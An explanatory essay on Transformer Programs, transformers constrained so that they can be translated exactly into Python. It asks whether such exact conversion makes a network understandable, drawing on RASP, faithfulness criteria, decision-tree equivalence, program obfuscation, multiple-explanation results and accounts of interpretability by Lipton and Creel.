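# Whether converting a neural network exactly into code makes it understandable to people

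## How a trained transformer is turned into a program

A Transformer Program is a neural network that a fixed set of rules can translate into ordinary computer code. Friedman, Wettig and Chen introduced the idea in *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023). They restricted the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, so tightly during training that every trained part corresponds to a few lines of Python. Their work belongs to interpretability, the field that tries to find out how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Most researchers in that field examine a network after training, which takes a lot of manual effort and produces a partial description. The code of a Transformer Program is a complete description, but people disagree about how much it helps someone understand what the network does.

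### Inside a transformer

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens. In a language model these are words or pieces of words, but in the small models discussed here they are mostly single letters and digits. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and keeps one list for each position in the sequence. Together, these lists are called the residual stream. The network's layers then run in order. Each layer reads from the residual stream, computes something and writes the result back, so later layers can use earlier results.

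A layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions, and a feed-forward layer, which computes new numbers from those at a single position. For each position, a head computes a *query* and compares it with a *key* at every other position (or only at earlier ones, if the designers have hidden the rest). Where the query and key match, the head copies a third quantity, the *value*, from the key's position to the query's. An ordinary head blends the values from many positions, weighted by how well they match. After the last layer, a classifier scores every possible answer, and the one with the highest score becomes the output.

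In an ordinary transformer, different heads may write to the same part of the residual stream, which makes it hard to work out which component supplied the information that a later one uses. Friedman and colleagues set out to remove this difficulty, among others.

### RASP, a language shaped like a transformer

The extracted programs are modeled on RASP, a small programming language for describing what a transformer could compute. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced the language. Every variable in RASP is a sequence as long as the input. For the input "hey", `tokens` is h, e, y and `indices` is 0, 1, 2. Some operations, which correspond to feed-forward layers, apply to each position separately. For example, `indices + 1` gives 1, 2, 3.

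In RASP, moving information from one position to another takes two operations, `select` and `aggregate`, which together correspond to an attention head. `select` compares keys with queries under some rule and records, for each position, which positions pass. `aggregate` then averages the values at those positions. If the first position selects only itself, the second selects the first two, and the third selects all three, aggregating the values 10, 20, 30 gives 10, 15, 20. If each position selects exactly one position, `aggregate` copies the value there. RASP can reverse a word this way in two lines. The first line matches each position with the one at the opposite end, and the second copies the tokens across, turning "hey" into "yeh".

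*Tracr* (2023), by Lindner and colleagues, added a compiler that turns RASP code into the weights of a working transformer. Friedman and colleagues wanted to do the reverse and turn a transformer trained on data into a program. At the time, nobody had a clear method for doing this with an arbitrary transformer, so they changed the transformer instead.

### The constraints

The first constraint is that the residual stream of a Transformer Program consists of named variables, each stored in its own slot. Most variables are categorical, meaning that they take one of *k* possible values, and are stored as *k* numbers, all 0 except for a single 1. The stream starts with two variables, `tokens` and `positions`. Each head then adds a new variable, and nothing overwrites the old ones. A network with L layers of H heads, and no feed-forward layers, therefore ends up with (2 + L × H) × *k* numbers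 at each position.

Reading is just as restricted, since each head reads one variable as its key, one as its query and one as its value. Three vectors record these choices, each with a 1 for the chosen variable and 0s elsewhere. A head in an ordinary transformer can read any mixture of what is in the residual stream.

The head also has to match queries to keys by a rule simple enough to write out. Friedman and colleagues call this rule a predicate. It is a *k*-by-*k* table of zeros and ones with exactly one 1 in each row, so each query value matches one key value. For example, one row could encode the rule "if the query is 5, match the key 4." The matrix of matches is S = Q P Kᵀ, where Q and K hold the query and key variables for all positions and P is the predicate table. The entry in row *i* and column *j* of S is 1 when the key at position *j* matches the query at position *i*.

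Friedman and colleagues set rules for when several positions hold the right key and when none do. If several match, the head selects the nearest, because a bias that shrinks with distance multiplies each entry of S. If none match, it selects the first token of the sequence. The head therefore always copies the value from exactly one position. This matters for the translation because a blend of two categories is not a category, so no later table would have an entry for it.

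To count, the design uses a second type of attention head, the numerical head, which has the same kind of predicate but adds up the values at all matching positions. One extra input variable equals 1 at every position, so summing it gives a count. For example, a head that matches 4 with 4 outputs the number of times 4 occurs. The counts are whole numbers with a known maximum, so every later component still has a finite list of possible inputs.

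The feed-forward layers can be translated into code because each variable has a finite number of possible values. Each layer reads two variables and writes one new categorical variable. During training, the layer is a small neural network whose weights are no easier to read than any others. But two variables with *k* values each have only *k*² combinations, so a program can run the trained layer on every combination and record the results in a lookup table. This table has 64 entries when *k* is 8 and 1,024 when *k* is 32, and it replaces the layer's weights.

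The last component is the linear classifier. Each value of each variable adds a learned weight to the score of each possible answer, and the model outputs the answer with the highest score. A count adds its weight multiplied by the count. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) notes that these weights never become discrete. In a conference talk, Friedman and colleagues also divided the model into a "discrete feature extractor" and a "continuous feature classifier". The Python code therefore comes with a table of decimal numbers, and the final answer depends on both.

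### Training and translation

Someone could fill in the switches and tables by hand, but learning them from data is awkward because standard training changes a network's numbers gradually, and a switch must be either 0 or 1. Friedman and colleagues therefore train a soft version of the model, in which each choice is a set of shares spread over the options. In the formula as restated in *Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025), an option's share is proportional to exp((*z* + *g*)/τ), where *z* is a learned score, *g* is random noise and τ is a setting called the temperature. Without the noise, two options with scores 1 and 0 get shares of about 58% and 42% at a temperature of 3, so the model uses a mixture. At 0.01, the first option gets practically everything. In their 2023 experiments, Friedman and colleagues lower the temperature from 3 to 0.01 over 250 passes through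 the training data, then fix each choice to its highest-scoring option, which can reduce accuracy.

The translation into Python is then mechanical. Each head becomes a predicate function, a chain of `if` statements that gives the key for each possible query value. Query values with the same key share a branch. A library function, `select_closest`, applies the nearest-match and fall-back rules, and `aggregate` copies the selected value. Each feed-forward layer becomes a function that looks up the entry in its table, with the most common entry as the default so that the code doesn't have to list it.

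Some of the converter's steps are meant to make the code easier to read. The network represents each token as a number from 0 to *k* − 1, and the converter replaces that number with the token's symbol. If a head copies tokens, its output variable must also have tokens as values, so the code can show "b" there too. The converter names variables after a component's position in the network. For example, `attn_0_3_outputs` holds the output of one particular head in the first layer. The conversion can be automatic because no one has to decide what each head is for, but this also means that the names don't indicate what the heads do.

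### A program with two heads

The smallest example in the 2023 paper shows all of this at a size a person can take in. The input alternates letters and numbers and ends with a letter. Within one sequence, a letter always has the same number after it. The model should give the number that followed the final letter earlier in the sequence, or "unknown" if that letter is new. For "a1b2b2a" the answer is 1. For "d2c4a2b" it is "unknown", because there is no earlier b.

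Friedman and colleagues generated 20,000 such sequences from four letters and four numbers, each ten tokens long including a start symbol. The network had two layers with one head each and no feed-forward layers, and each position could use only earlier positions. They trained it from five random starting points and kept the best result. With *k* set to 10, the finished network has four variables (tokens, positions and one output per head), or 40 numbers at each position.

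Even this small example allows a large number of possible programs. Each of the first head's three switches selects one of two variables, which gives 8 combinations, and the head's predicate can take 10¹⁰ forms. Each of the second head's three switches selects one of three variables, which gives 27 combinations, and its predicate can also take 10¹⁰ forms. Together, these allow about 2 × 10²² pairs of heads. Training produced a pair that gets every sequence in the held-out test set right.

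Its first head uses `positions` as both key and query and `tokens` as the value. The predicate matches position 2 with position 1, position 3 with position 2, and so on up to position 8, so the head copies the previous token. The second head uses `tokens` as its query and the first head's output as its key, and its predicate matches each of the letters a to d with itself. At a letter, it selects an earlier position where the first head has stored that same letter. This position comes directly after an earlier occurrence of the letter, so the token there is the number the task requires, and the second head copies it.

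Here is the whole run on "a1b2b2a", with the start symbol at position 0:

| Position | Token | First head copies | Second head copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | start | start |
| 1 | a | start | start |
| 2 | 1 | a | start |
| 3 | b | 1 | start |
| 4 | 2 | b | start |
| 5 | b | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | b | start |
| 7 | a | 2 | 1 |

At position 7 the query is a. The only earlier position where the first head stored an a is position 2, so the second head copies the token there, which is 1. At position 5 the query is b, the match is position 4, and the second head copies a 2. The b at position 3 is the first b in the sequence, so nothing matches and the second head returns the start symbol, which the classifier can treat as "unknown". The second head also returns the start symbol at every number, but the task requires answers only at letters.

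Researchers had found this arrangement of two heads, called an "induction head", in ordinary transformers before 2023, and it doesn't seem to be a product of the constraints. The post *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Bakalova, 2026) describes a program recovered from an ordinary transformer that had learned to copy strings. The program has the same two steps, one that fetches the preceding symbol and one that finds the symbol that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one.

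In the first head's predicate, position 9 shares a branch with position 1, and both match position 0. A head that always copied the previous token would match position 9 with position 8. The slip appears to be harmless, since position 9 is the last place in the longest sequences and no search from a later letter depends on what the head stores there. The 2023 talk sums up this head as "copies the previous token". That summary describes what the head is useful for but is slightly wrong about the code, and most people would probably accept it as a better account than the code itself.

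This program is close to the most favourable case possible. Lai-Dang and colleagues trained a program for the same task with the original method and counted 107 lines in all. Each head does a single job that has a short name.

### "Easy to interpret"

Friedman and colleagues write in the abstract of their 2023 paper that Transformer Programs in general "are easy to interpret", and in the introduction they call the Python version considerably easier to interpret than the transformer it came from. They are more guarded in the closing discussion. Under the heading "Are the programs interpretable?", they grant that "one might question whether programs are actually easier to understand", especially when harder tasks lead to larger programs.

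They reply in part that the code lets a person trace how information passes between positions and components, and that ordinary programming tools work on it, such as a debugger that stops the program at a chosen line and shows the variables. They claim less for complex tasks than for the two-head program. They suggest seeing a large program as "a collection of individually interpretable feature functions, rather than a single interpretable algorithm". Their example is a program that labels names in news text. One of its heads copies a category of the preceding word, and the score for "location" rises when that category is the one containing prepositions such as "at" and "In". A person can understand that head without knowing anything about the other heads. They also concede that learned programs "can still be complicated and non-intuitive".

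These statements are compatible if "easy to interpret" means easier than a matrix of raw weights. They conflict if it means that reading the code shows someone how the network solves its task, which is the meaning people tend to care about. Whether larger programs are easy to interpret in this second sense depends a good deal on whether understanding the pieces is enough to understand the whole. Lee and colleagues have some evidence that it may not be. They studied two programs with 96 learned components each, trained to rank symbols by frequency, and traced particular wrong answers to their causes in the code. They did not recover the full ranking algorithm of either program, and they conclude that understanding one takes more than reading each component separately.

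The difficulty also arises with networks that were not built for translation. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) show that ordinary trained transformers of a certain type can be translated exactly into a RASP dialect called D-RASP, provided that one component behaves linearly. But they write that faithful translation alone "does not yield interpretability", because the raw program grows exponentially with the number of layers. They had to cut the programs down before a person could read them, and for some networks this failed.

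## What an exact conversion keeps the same

Researchers can mean several things when they call the translation of a network into a program "exact". The program may give the same outputs as the network on the tested inputs, or on every input in a stated domain, such as all sequences of up to seven symbols. It may also reach those outputs by the same internal steps. Finally, its variables may correspond to concepts that a person would use to explain the task, such as "the previous letter" or "the number of open brackets". The rules that translate a Transformer Program guarantee the same outputs across the whole domain and, with a qualification, the same steps, but they don't guarantee that the variables correspond to such concepts.

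### What the translation rules guarantee

Testing a sample of inputs can't prove that a program and a network agree on every input. Lee and colleagues trained a Transformer Program to label each symbol in a sequence with the number of times it occurs. It got its whole test set right, but given seven copies of the symbol 4, a sequence the training setup allowed, it answers 6 at every position instead of 7. They also ran a separate model of the same size on all 335,922 possible inputs and found 42 failures, about one in 8,000. These tests compared models with the correct answers, but a sample can just as easily miss disagreements this rare between a program and a network.

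Each discrete component of a Transformer Program has a finite number of possible inputs, and the converter writes code that gives the same output as the component for every one of them, so the translation doesn't depend on a sample of inputs. The first layers of the program and the network start from the same tokens and positions, so they write the same variables. The next layers then read the same variables, and so on up to the classifier. The program and the network also agree on inputs the network gets wrong. The program that answers 6 for seven 4s is an accurate translation because the network's classifier has no label for 7 and the network also answers 6.

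The same reasoning shows that the code's internal steps match the network's, if a "step" means the work of a whole component. The steps within a feed-forward layer differ, because the lookup table records only the layer's inputs and outputs.

Rounding the classifier's decimal weights could also make the program's answer differ from the network's. For one input to a program that ranks symbols by frequency, Lee and colleagues report that the two highest-scoring answers had totals of 13.77100 and 13.76628, which are equal when rounded to two decimals.

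Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, state the difference between matching outputs and matching steps more formally. They split a network and a proposed interpretation of it into the same number of components. A function α turns the network's numbers into the interpretation's symbols, and a function γ turns symbols back into numbers. They then set four conditions:

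- **Prefix equivalence:** the interpretation runs from the start up to some component, and its result must match the network's at that point.
- **Component equivalence:** each component of the interpretation receives the network's own state (as symbols) and must produce the right next state.
- **Prefix replaceability:** the interpretation's result up to some component goes back into the network, and the final output must stay the same.
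- **Component replaceability:** the same must hold when a single component of the interpretation takes the place of its counterpart.

Each condition must hold with probability at least 1 − ε on inputs from a chosen distribution. Checking components one at a time isn't enough, because errors can add up. If each of ten components disagrees with the network on 1% of inputs, the whole chain can disagree on as many as 10%.

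For a hard Transformer Program, ε is zero in all four conditions, apart from rounding, because α only has to identify which of a variable's *k* slots contains the 1. Palumbo and colleagues studied an ordinary two-layer transformer, so they had to estimate ε from test data. Their network classifies logical formulas with ten clauses by whether they can be true. They concluded that it first parses the formula into clauses and then tries different values for the variables.

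None of the four conditions requires the symbols to mean anything to a person. Palumbo and colleagues set that question aside as "domain-specific and subjective", and translating a Transformer Program into code doesn't settle it either. In a program that Friedman and colleagues trained to sort short sequences, one attention head matches the first two positions to a 1 and the next four to a 4. The Python code reproduces this exactly, but few people would explain sorting that way.

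### Which network the program matches

The guarantee holds for the hard model, in which every choice is fixed to one option. It doesn't hold for the soft model that training adjusts, which can behave very differently. Lee and colleagues reported an example from a network that adds numbers of one or two digits. After 71 passes through the training data, the soft model got 90.50% of whole answers right, while the program extracted from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) got 14.16% right on 5,000 examples. The scoring rules differed slightly, but this can't explain the gap, because the program's rule was more lenient. It ignored filler positions that the other rule counted.

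The likely cause is that the soft model was still using mixtures. If the temperature followed the study's usual schedule over the full 500 passes, it was about 1.3 at this point. Ignoring the random noise, two options with scores 1 and 0 then get shares of about 68% and 32%. A head with these shares reads a blend of two variables, and the later components have adapted to that blend. Fixing the choice gives the first option a 100% share, so the later components receive inputs unlike those they learned from. A network with many such mixtures can lose most of its accuracy when its choices are fixed.

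Training for longer lets the network adapt as the choices sharpen, but doesn't reliably solve the problem. The same addition run ended at 56.12%, about 34 points below its soft peak. Lee and colleagues also trained five networks on a task called double histogram, which requires counting how many distinct symbols share each symbol's frequency. All five scored above 99.89% at some point while soft, but their final scores ranged from 32.01% to 100%, and only one kept a perfect score.

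The translation was correct in these cases. The program that scored 14.16% exactly describes a hard model that is bad at addition. If people choose to run the hard model instead of the soft one, the program describes the system they are using, but that system is less accurate. The extracted program can't be used to explain the soft model's accuracy.

### Same outputs by different means

Even when outputs agree very closely, the steps behind them can differ. For example, different sorting algorithms use different steps to put the same list in the same order. Olah (2025) constructed a much smaller example in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*. The note is informal, and Olah asks readers to treat it as very preliminary.

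The original network computes the absolute value of each number in a list, using two neurons per number: |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Olah trained a *transcoder* to replace this network. A transcoder learns to predict a layer's output from its input while keeping as few of its features active as possible, which makes it easier to study than the original neurons. On random lists, the transcoder recovered the two-neuron solution almost exactly.

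Olah then repeated one list, with 1 in its first three places and 0 everywhere else, until it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed an extra feature for this list, which adds *p* × ReLU(λ*p*·*x* − *b*) to the output, where *p* is the repeated list, *x* is the input, and λ and *b* are learned numbers. If λ were 1 and *b* were 2, for example, the feature would output exactly *p* when given *p*, and nothing when the first three numbers of the input add up to 2 or less. Training rewards this because the transcoder can then output *p* with one active feature instead of three.

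The transcoder still gives the right answer for *p*, but the original network doesn't treat that list specially. A person who studied the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the network had memorized an example. The two could also give different outputs on new inputs, because the original network's first output depends only on the first input, whereas the memorizing feature makes it depend on the second and third as well. Olah found that penalizing this kind of mismatch during training largely removed the feature, at least in the toy case.

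RASP programs can differ in the same way. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four sort the list and then inspect it, and two count and look for duplicates. They generated 100 transformers from each program, all at least 96% accurate, so accuracy alone would hardly separate them. Comparing the models' internal states did separate them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity of these states averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between the sorting and counting programs.

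The converter for Transformer Programs is safe from the transcoder's mistake because it doesn't learn from examples. It also has to match the hard model's variables after every component. Olah suggests that two sorting algorithms whose memory had to match after every step would probably have to be the same algorithm.

### The triviality argument

An exact conversion of the hard model therefore keeps quite a lot the same. A simple argument suggests that this still can't be enough for understanding:

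1. A network's weights, together with the code that runs them, already form a program that computes exactly what the network computes.
2. A table of all the network's answers computes the same outputs too, and so does a decision tree for a large class of networks.
3. A person can have any of these programs in full and not understand how the network solves its task.
4. So having an exact program is not sufficient for understanding.

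The first premise is hard to deny. Palumbo and colleagues explicitly treat a neural network as a program in a language whose basic operations are layers. Because this program is the network itself, it meets a requirement to have the same internal steps as well as the same outputs.

An answer table is just as easy to describe. The task for the two-head program in the previous section has nine symbols after the start symbol, each with four options, so a table needs at most 262,144 rows. Each row would be correct, but none would contain anything about heads, keys or earlier letters.

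Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, showed that a decision tree can exactly reproduce any network whose neurons compute piecewise linear functions, such as ReLU. For a given input, each ReLU neuron is either on or off. Given which neurons are on, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The tree checks the neurons one at a time and ends in a leaf that holds the formula for that combination. For the absolute-value network, it checks whether x is above 0. If so, the output is x, and otherwise it is −x. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) formally proves the equivalence for feedforward ReLU networks.

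The size of the tree is the obvious difficulty. Sixty-four neurons can have up to 2⁶⁴ on–off patterns, about 18 billion billion. Many patterns never occur (x and −x can't both be above 0, for instance), but a large network still has an enormous number.

Aytekin would reject the third premise. In the abstract of the 2022 paper, Aytekin concludes from the equivalence that neural networks "are indeed interpretable by design". Monke, Fresz and colleagues disagree in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025), which presents a much faster way to build such trees. Their method creates only the branches that at least one training example uses, and can add others later. They estimate that converting a network with 10,000 hidden neurons would take between 3 and 30 minutes and up to 630 gigabytes of memory. But they describe the trees as about as complex as the networks,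 and write that without further simplification "this interpretability remains theoretical in nature". They then summarize the trees by how much each input contributes to the result.

Monke and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument. A node in one of these trees typically tests whether a weighted sum of many inputs is above zero, so the reader still has to interpret the same kind of weights as before. The tree for the absolute-value network is easy to understand because it has two leaves, and the original network is easy to understand for much the same reason.

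| Program | Same outputs on all inputs | Same internal steps |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and the code that runs them | Yes | Yes |
| Table of all answers | Yes | No |
| Full decision tree | Yes | Yes, neuron by neuron |
| Program extracted from the hard model | Yes | Yes, component by component |

By these criteria, the extracted program is no better than the weights, so if it is easier to understand, something other than exactness must be responsible. The program may still be understandable, and exactness is still useful because it protects against false descriptions of the hard model. Olah distinguishes between whether a description captures the true mechanism and whether it does so simply. A true but complicated description slows learning about the network, while a false one can mislead people.

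### Obfuscated programs

Answer tables and decision trees are hard to understand partly because they are so large, so the triviality argument leaves open whether an exact program of moderate size would be understandable. The strongest reason to doubt that it would be is program obfuscation, the deliberate scrambling of code so that it still works but readers can no longer tell how.

*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2001) defines an obfuscator as an efficient procedure that turns one program into another that computes the same function. The new program may be larger and slower, but only by a polynomial factor. It must also act as a "virtual black box", meaning that anything an efficient algorithm can compute from the code could also be computed efficiently just by running the program on inputs and looking at the outputs.

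"On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs" proves that no obfuscator can scramble every program so that its code reveals only what someone could learn by running it. The proof uses a pair of programs. The first returns a secret value β when given a secret input α, and 0 for any other input. The second takes a program as input and checks whether it returns β when given α. Anyone who has code for the first program, however scrambled, can feed it to the second and get a "yes". Someone who can only try inputs on the first would have to guess α. The first program's code therefore always reveals something that its outputs alone don't.

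This only slightly supports people who value having the code, because the obfuscated code leaks just the answer to a yes-or-no question about a contrived program, which is much less than how a program works. The proof also rules out only an obfuscator that succeeds on every program. Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient algorithm should be able to tell their obfuscated versions apart. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2021), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, showed how to achieve this under established cryptographic assumptions. If a tidy program and a convoluted one had the same length and computed the same function, nobody could feasibly tell from the obfuscated code which one it came from.

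An obfuscator preserves only a program's outputs, while the translation of a Transformer Program also preserves the network's steps. This helps only if those steps are understandable. If a network computed its answers in a scrambled way, a step-by-step translation would be scrambled too. There's no particular reason to expect ordinary training to produce such a network, but a readable program would still depend on the network's steps not being scrambled, which exact conversion doesn't ensure.

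### Does a restricted language help?

Extracted programs may be easier to understand than raw weights because they use a small set of operations rather than arbitrary Python. A reader knows in advance that a categorical head copies from exactly one position and that a feed-forward layer reads at most two variables, and can't assume such limits when reading raw weights. Palumbo and colleagues likewise allow the language of an interpretation to be less expressive than the network's, to help human readers.

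In preliminary experiments, Friedman and colleagues relaxed the rule that each query value matches a single key value. They found that the models performed about as well as before but were harder to understand. This is a little evidence that the rule makes individual attention heads clearer.

It is less helpful with whole programs. Lee and colleagues wrote a program by hand, within the restrictions and with only two layers, that ranks symbols by frequency and breaks ties by which symbol came first. A head's matching rule can check whether two values are equal, but not directly whether one position comes before another. The program therefore collects each symbol's count and first position, then looks up the answer in a table that grows roughly as N^V, where N is the sequence length and V is the number of symbols. With six symbols, N^V is a million at length 10 and 64 million at length 20.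 Most of the program is close to being a table of answers, though Lee and colleagues don't claim that it is the smallest solution.

The restrictions don't exclude obfuscated programs either. A head can copy a symbol from any position to any other, and a two-variable lookup table can act as any logic gate, so a Transformer Program with enough layers could carry out any logic circuit of fixed size, including a scrambled one. The restricted language limits what each component can do, but not how many components there are or how they fit together. It makes a single head easier to describe than a block of weights, but whether someone can understand the full program has to be tested on people.

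### More than one program for one network

A network can be written as more than one program, although the discussion so far has assumed that there is only one to find. Some of the differences are superficial. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that the same discrete model could be expressed as Python in many ways, and they chose a form that works well with a debugger. A more serious possibility is that a network fits several different explanations of what it computes.

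Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is 1.

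The researchers first looked for parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly on their own, and found 85. For each part, they counted the ways of assigning logic gates to its neurons that fit the neurons' activity. They found an average of 535.8 ways per part, or about 45,500 in total. In a second search, they started with two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could be carrying out their steps. A group counted as a match only if changing a value in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network had the same effect on the output. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

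As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from parts of the network, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, a search of just the last few layers found 3,209 parts that reproduced the behavior of those layers.

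These results apply only partly to Transformer Programs. Méloux and colleagues allowed an explanation to leave out most of the network and had to decide what each neuron stands for. The translation of a Transformer Program includes every component, and the design specifies which values each variable can take. Méloux and colleagues suggest that requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's states could reduce the ambiguity.

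The ambiguity returns when someone summarizes the code. In the two-head program, "copies the previous token" and the slightly different rule in the code both lead to the right answers. A program with thousands of lines can have many more competing summaries, and having the exact code doesn't determine which one to choose.

Having hundreds of candidate explanations may not always be a problem. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Several explanations may likewise work equally well for predicting or controlling a network. But having so many is a real obstacle to finding out which algorithm the network actually uses, which could matter if, for example, different algorithms would fail in different situations.

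Faithfulness may also be a matter of degree. Olah thinks it probably is in practice, and Palumbo and colleagues allow for degrees through the ε in their definition. In work on D-RASP, a shortened program is acceptable if it matches the network's predictions on 90% of inputs. One could also require only that replacing the network with the program doesn't reduce accuracy, but two equally accurate systems can make their mistakes on different inputs. A program that matches 90% of a network's outputs may share most of the network's steps or none of them, so a high degree of one kind of sameness doesn't imply much about the others.

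## What counts as understanding a program

If an exact program isn't enough for understanding, researchers don't agree on what else a person needs. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that researchers who study networks' internal mechanisms have no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers routinely called models interpretable without saying what the word meant, and asked anyone making the claim to choose a definition first.

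Understanding an extracted program could mean at least five things: being able to work out its output by hand, explain each of its parts, explain why it gave one particular answer, state the algorithm it follows, or predict its failures and change it on purpose. Someone can have one of these abilities without the others. The two programs that Lee and colleagues trained to rank symbols by frequency are a good test, because the researchers had all of the code and worked through parts of it in detail.

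### Working out the output by hand

Lipton calls a model *simulatable* if a person can contemplate the whole of it at once. In practice, someone with the input and the model's parameters must be able to go through every calculation behind a prediction in "reasonable time". Lipton doesn't say how long that is, but argues that human abilities are limited enough for the plausible answers to span only several orders of magnitude. By this standard, no type of model is automatically understandable. Lipton writes that unwieldy lists of rules and deep decision trees can be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network. This applies to extracted programs, which consist mostly of rules and tables.

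Lipton also separates the size of a model from the work needed for one prediction. The answer table from the previous section is enormous, but using it takes a single lookup. A person could get any answer from it in seconds and learn nothing about how the task works, so a short calculation isn't enough for understanding.

The two-head program is small in both respects, but the frequency-ranking programs are not. Each has four layers with 16 attention heads and 8 feed-forward components per layer, or 96 learned components. One has 2,145 lines and the other 2,022, including blank lines and comments but not the separate file of classifier weights. An input of seven symbols takes up eight positions with the start symbol, so a person simulating the program would have to apply a component 768 times, which would take a little over two hours at ten seconds each. The person would then have to add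 up the classifier's scores from nearly 700 numbers per position (almost 100 variables, each with a weight for each of seven possible answers).

A patient person could probably do this, though we would need experiments with readers to know how reliably. But after the two hours, the person probably wouldn't know much more about how the program ranks symbols than before.

### Explaining the parts, and explaining the training

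Lipton calls a model *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a medical decision tree might stand for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. He warns that some of these explanations are fragile. The weights of a linear model, which seem to show how strongly each feature is associated with the outcome, depend on which other features the model includes. Vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency. The same caution applies to extracted programs, because their last step is a linear classifier.

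Lipton's third notion, *algorithmic transparency*, is about the learning algorithm, not the one the model has learned. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will converge to a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. Deep networks have no such guarantee. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how these models learn but not what they learn.

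Transformer Programs don't have algorithmic transparency in this sense either. When Lee and colleagues trained frequency-ranking models from different random starting points, the share of complete answers that were correct ranged from 6.7% to 19.1%. In a related experiment, they requested 50,000 training examples instead of 20,000, and the average share of correct output symbols fell from 81.78% to 69.16%. All five new models did worse than all five old ones. Someone who understood the training process could presumably have predicted this drop.

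Later papers use Lipton's terms differently, which makes claims about transparency hard to compare. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies "algorithmic transparency" to models whose mathematical steps from input to output can be examined. Every extracted program meets that definition, but so does a matrix of raw weights. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats any simulatable model as decomposable and algorithmically transparent too. Under Lipton's definitions, a model can be simulatable without being algorithmically transparent. For example, the two-head program is easy to simulate, but Friedman and colleagues had no guarantee that training would find it.

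### One answer or the whole algorithm

The philosopher Kathleen Creel divides up the subject in a way that suits computer programs better. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of knowledge:

- **Functional transparency** is knowing which algorithm a program follows, meaning the high-level rules by which it turns inputs into outputs.
- **Structural transparency** is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Being able to read the code isn't enough. A person has to understand how the code as written brings about the result.
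- **Run transparency** is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including the data and the hardware. Cosmic rays can corrupt the data on balloon-borne telescopes, for instance, and nobody could discover this from the code alone.

A person can understand a program in one way but not another. For example, someone may know that a program sorts a list by repeatedly swapping neighboring items without knowing how its code does this, or may follow every line of the code without recognizing the method.

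Creel criticizes Lipton's simulatability because stepping through the calculation for one input shows only one path through a program, and some paths are much easier to follow than others. Creel asks whether a model should count as transparent if the only path a person could trace was one that immediately produced an error message. Tracing every path would be better, but there are far too many, and a person would need to know how the parts fit together just to be sure no path was missed. Creel concludes that what matters is knowing how the parts relate to each other.

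Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from the idea that an explanation answers a "why" question. They connect understanding with compression, saying that a person understands a set of observations if a shorter explanation lets the person reproduce those observations or predict new ones. Compression alone is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

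Ayonrinde and Jaburi also use three levels of analysis from the vision scientist David Marr. The top level covers what a system computes and why, the middle level its algorithm and how it represents information, and the bottom level the physical machinery. Researchers know practically everything about a neural network at the bottom level, because they have all its weights. Yet, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi write, "we understand each individual part; however, we do not understand the system".

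An extracted program falls somewhere between the bottom and middle levels. Its variables and rules are more abstract than matrix multiplication, and its steps match the network's, which is the kind of faithfulness Ayonrinde and Jaburi want from an explanation. But if the program takes two thousand lines to rank seven symbols, a person who has read it may still be unable to describe its method.

The researcher Lucius Bushnaq makes a similar point in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of informal forum posts. Bushnaq describes not understanding how GPT-4 can talk, just as a 17th-century scholar wouldn't understand how a Toyota Corolla can move. A description of every plate and cable wouldn't be the right remedy. "What I want right now is a basic understanding of combustion engines", Bushnaq writes. For GPT-4, this would ideally be a sketch of Python code that can talk and that Bushnaq could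 write without training a model.

Extracted programs are already in Python, so the important condition is that a person could write the code. This gives a demanding test of whether someone knows an algorithm, which is whether they could write a new program that works by the same method. Anyone who has followed the two-head program could do this. Its method is to find where the final letter occurred before and copy the number after it.

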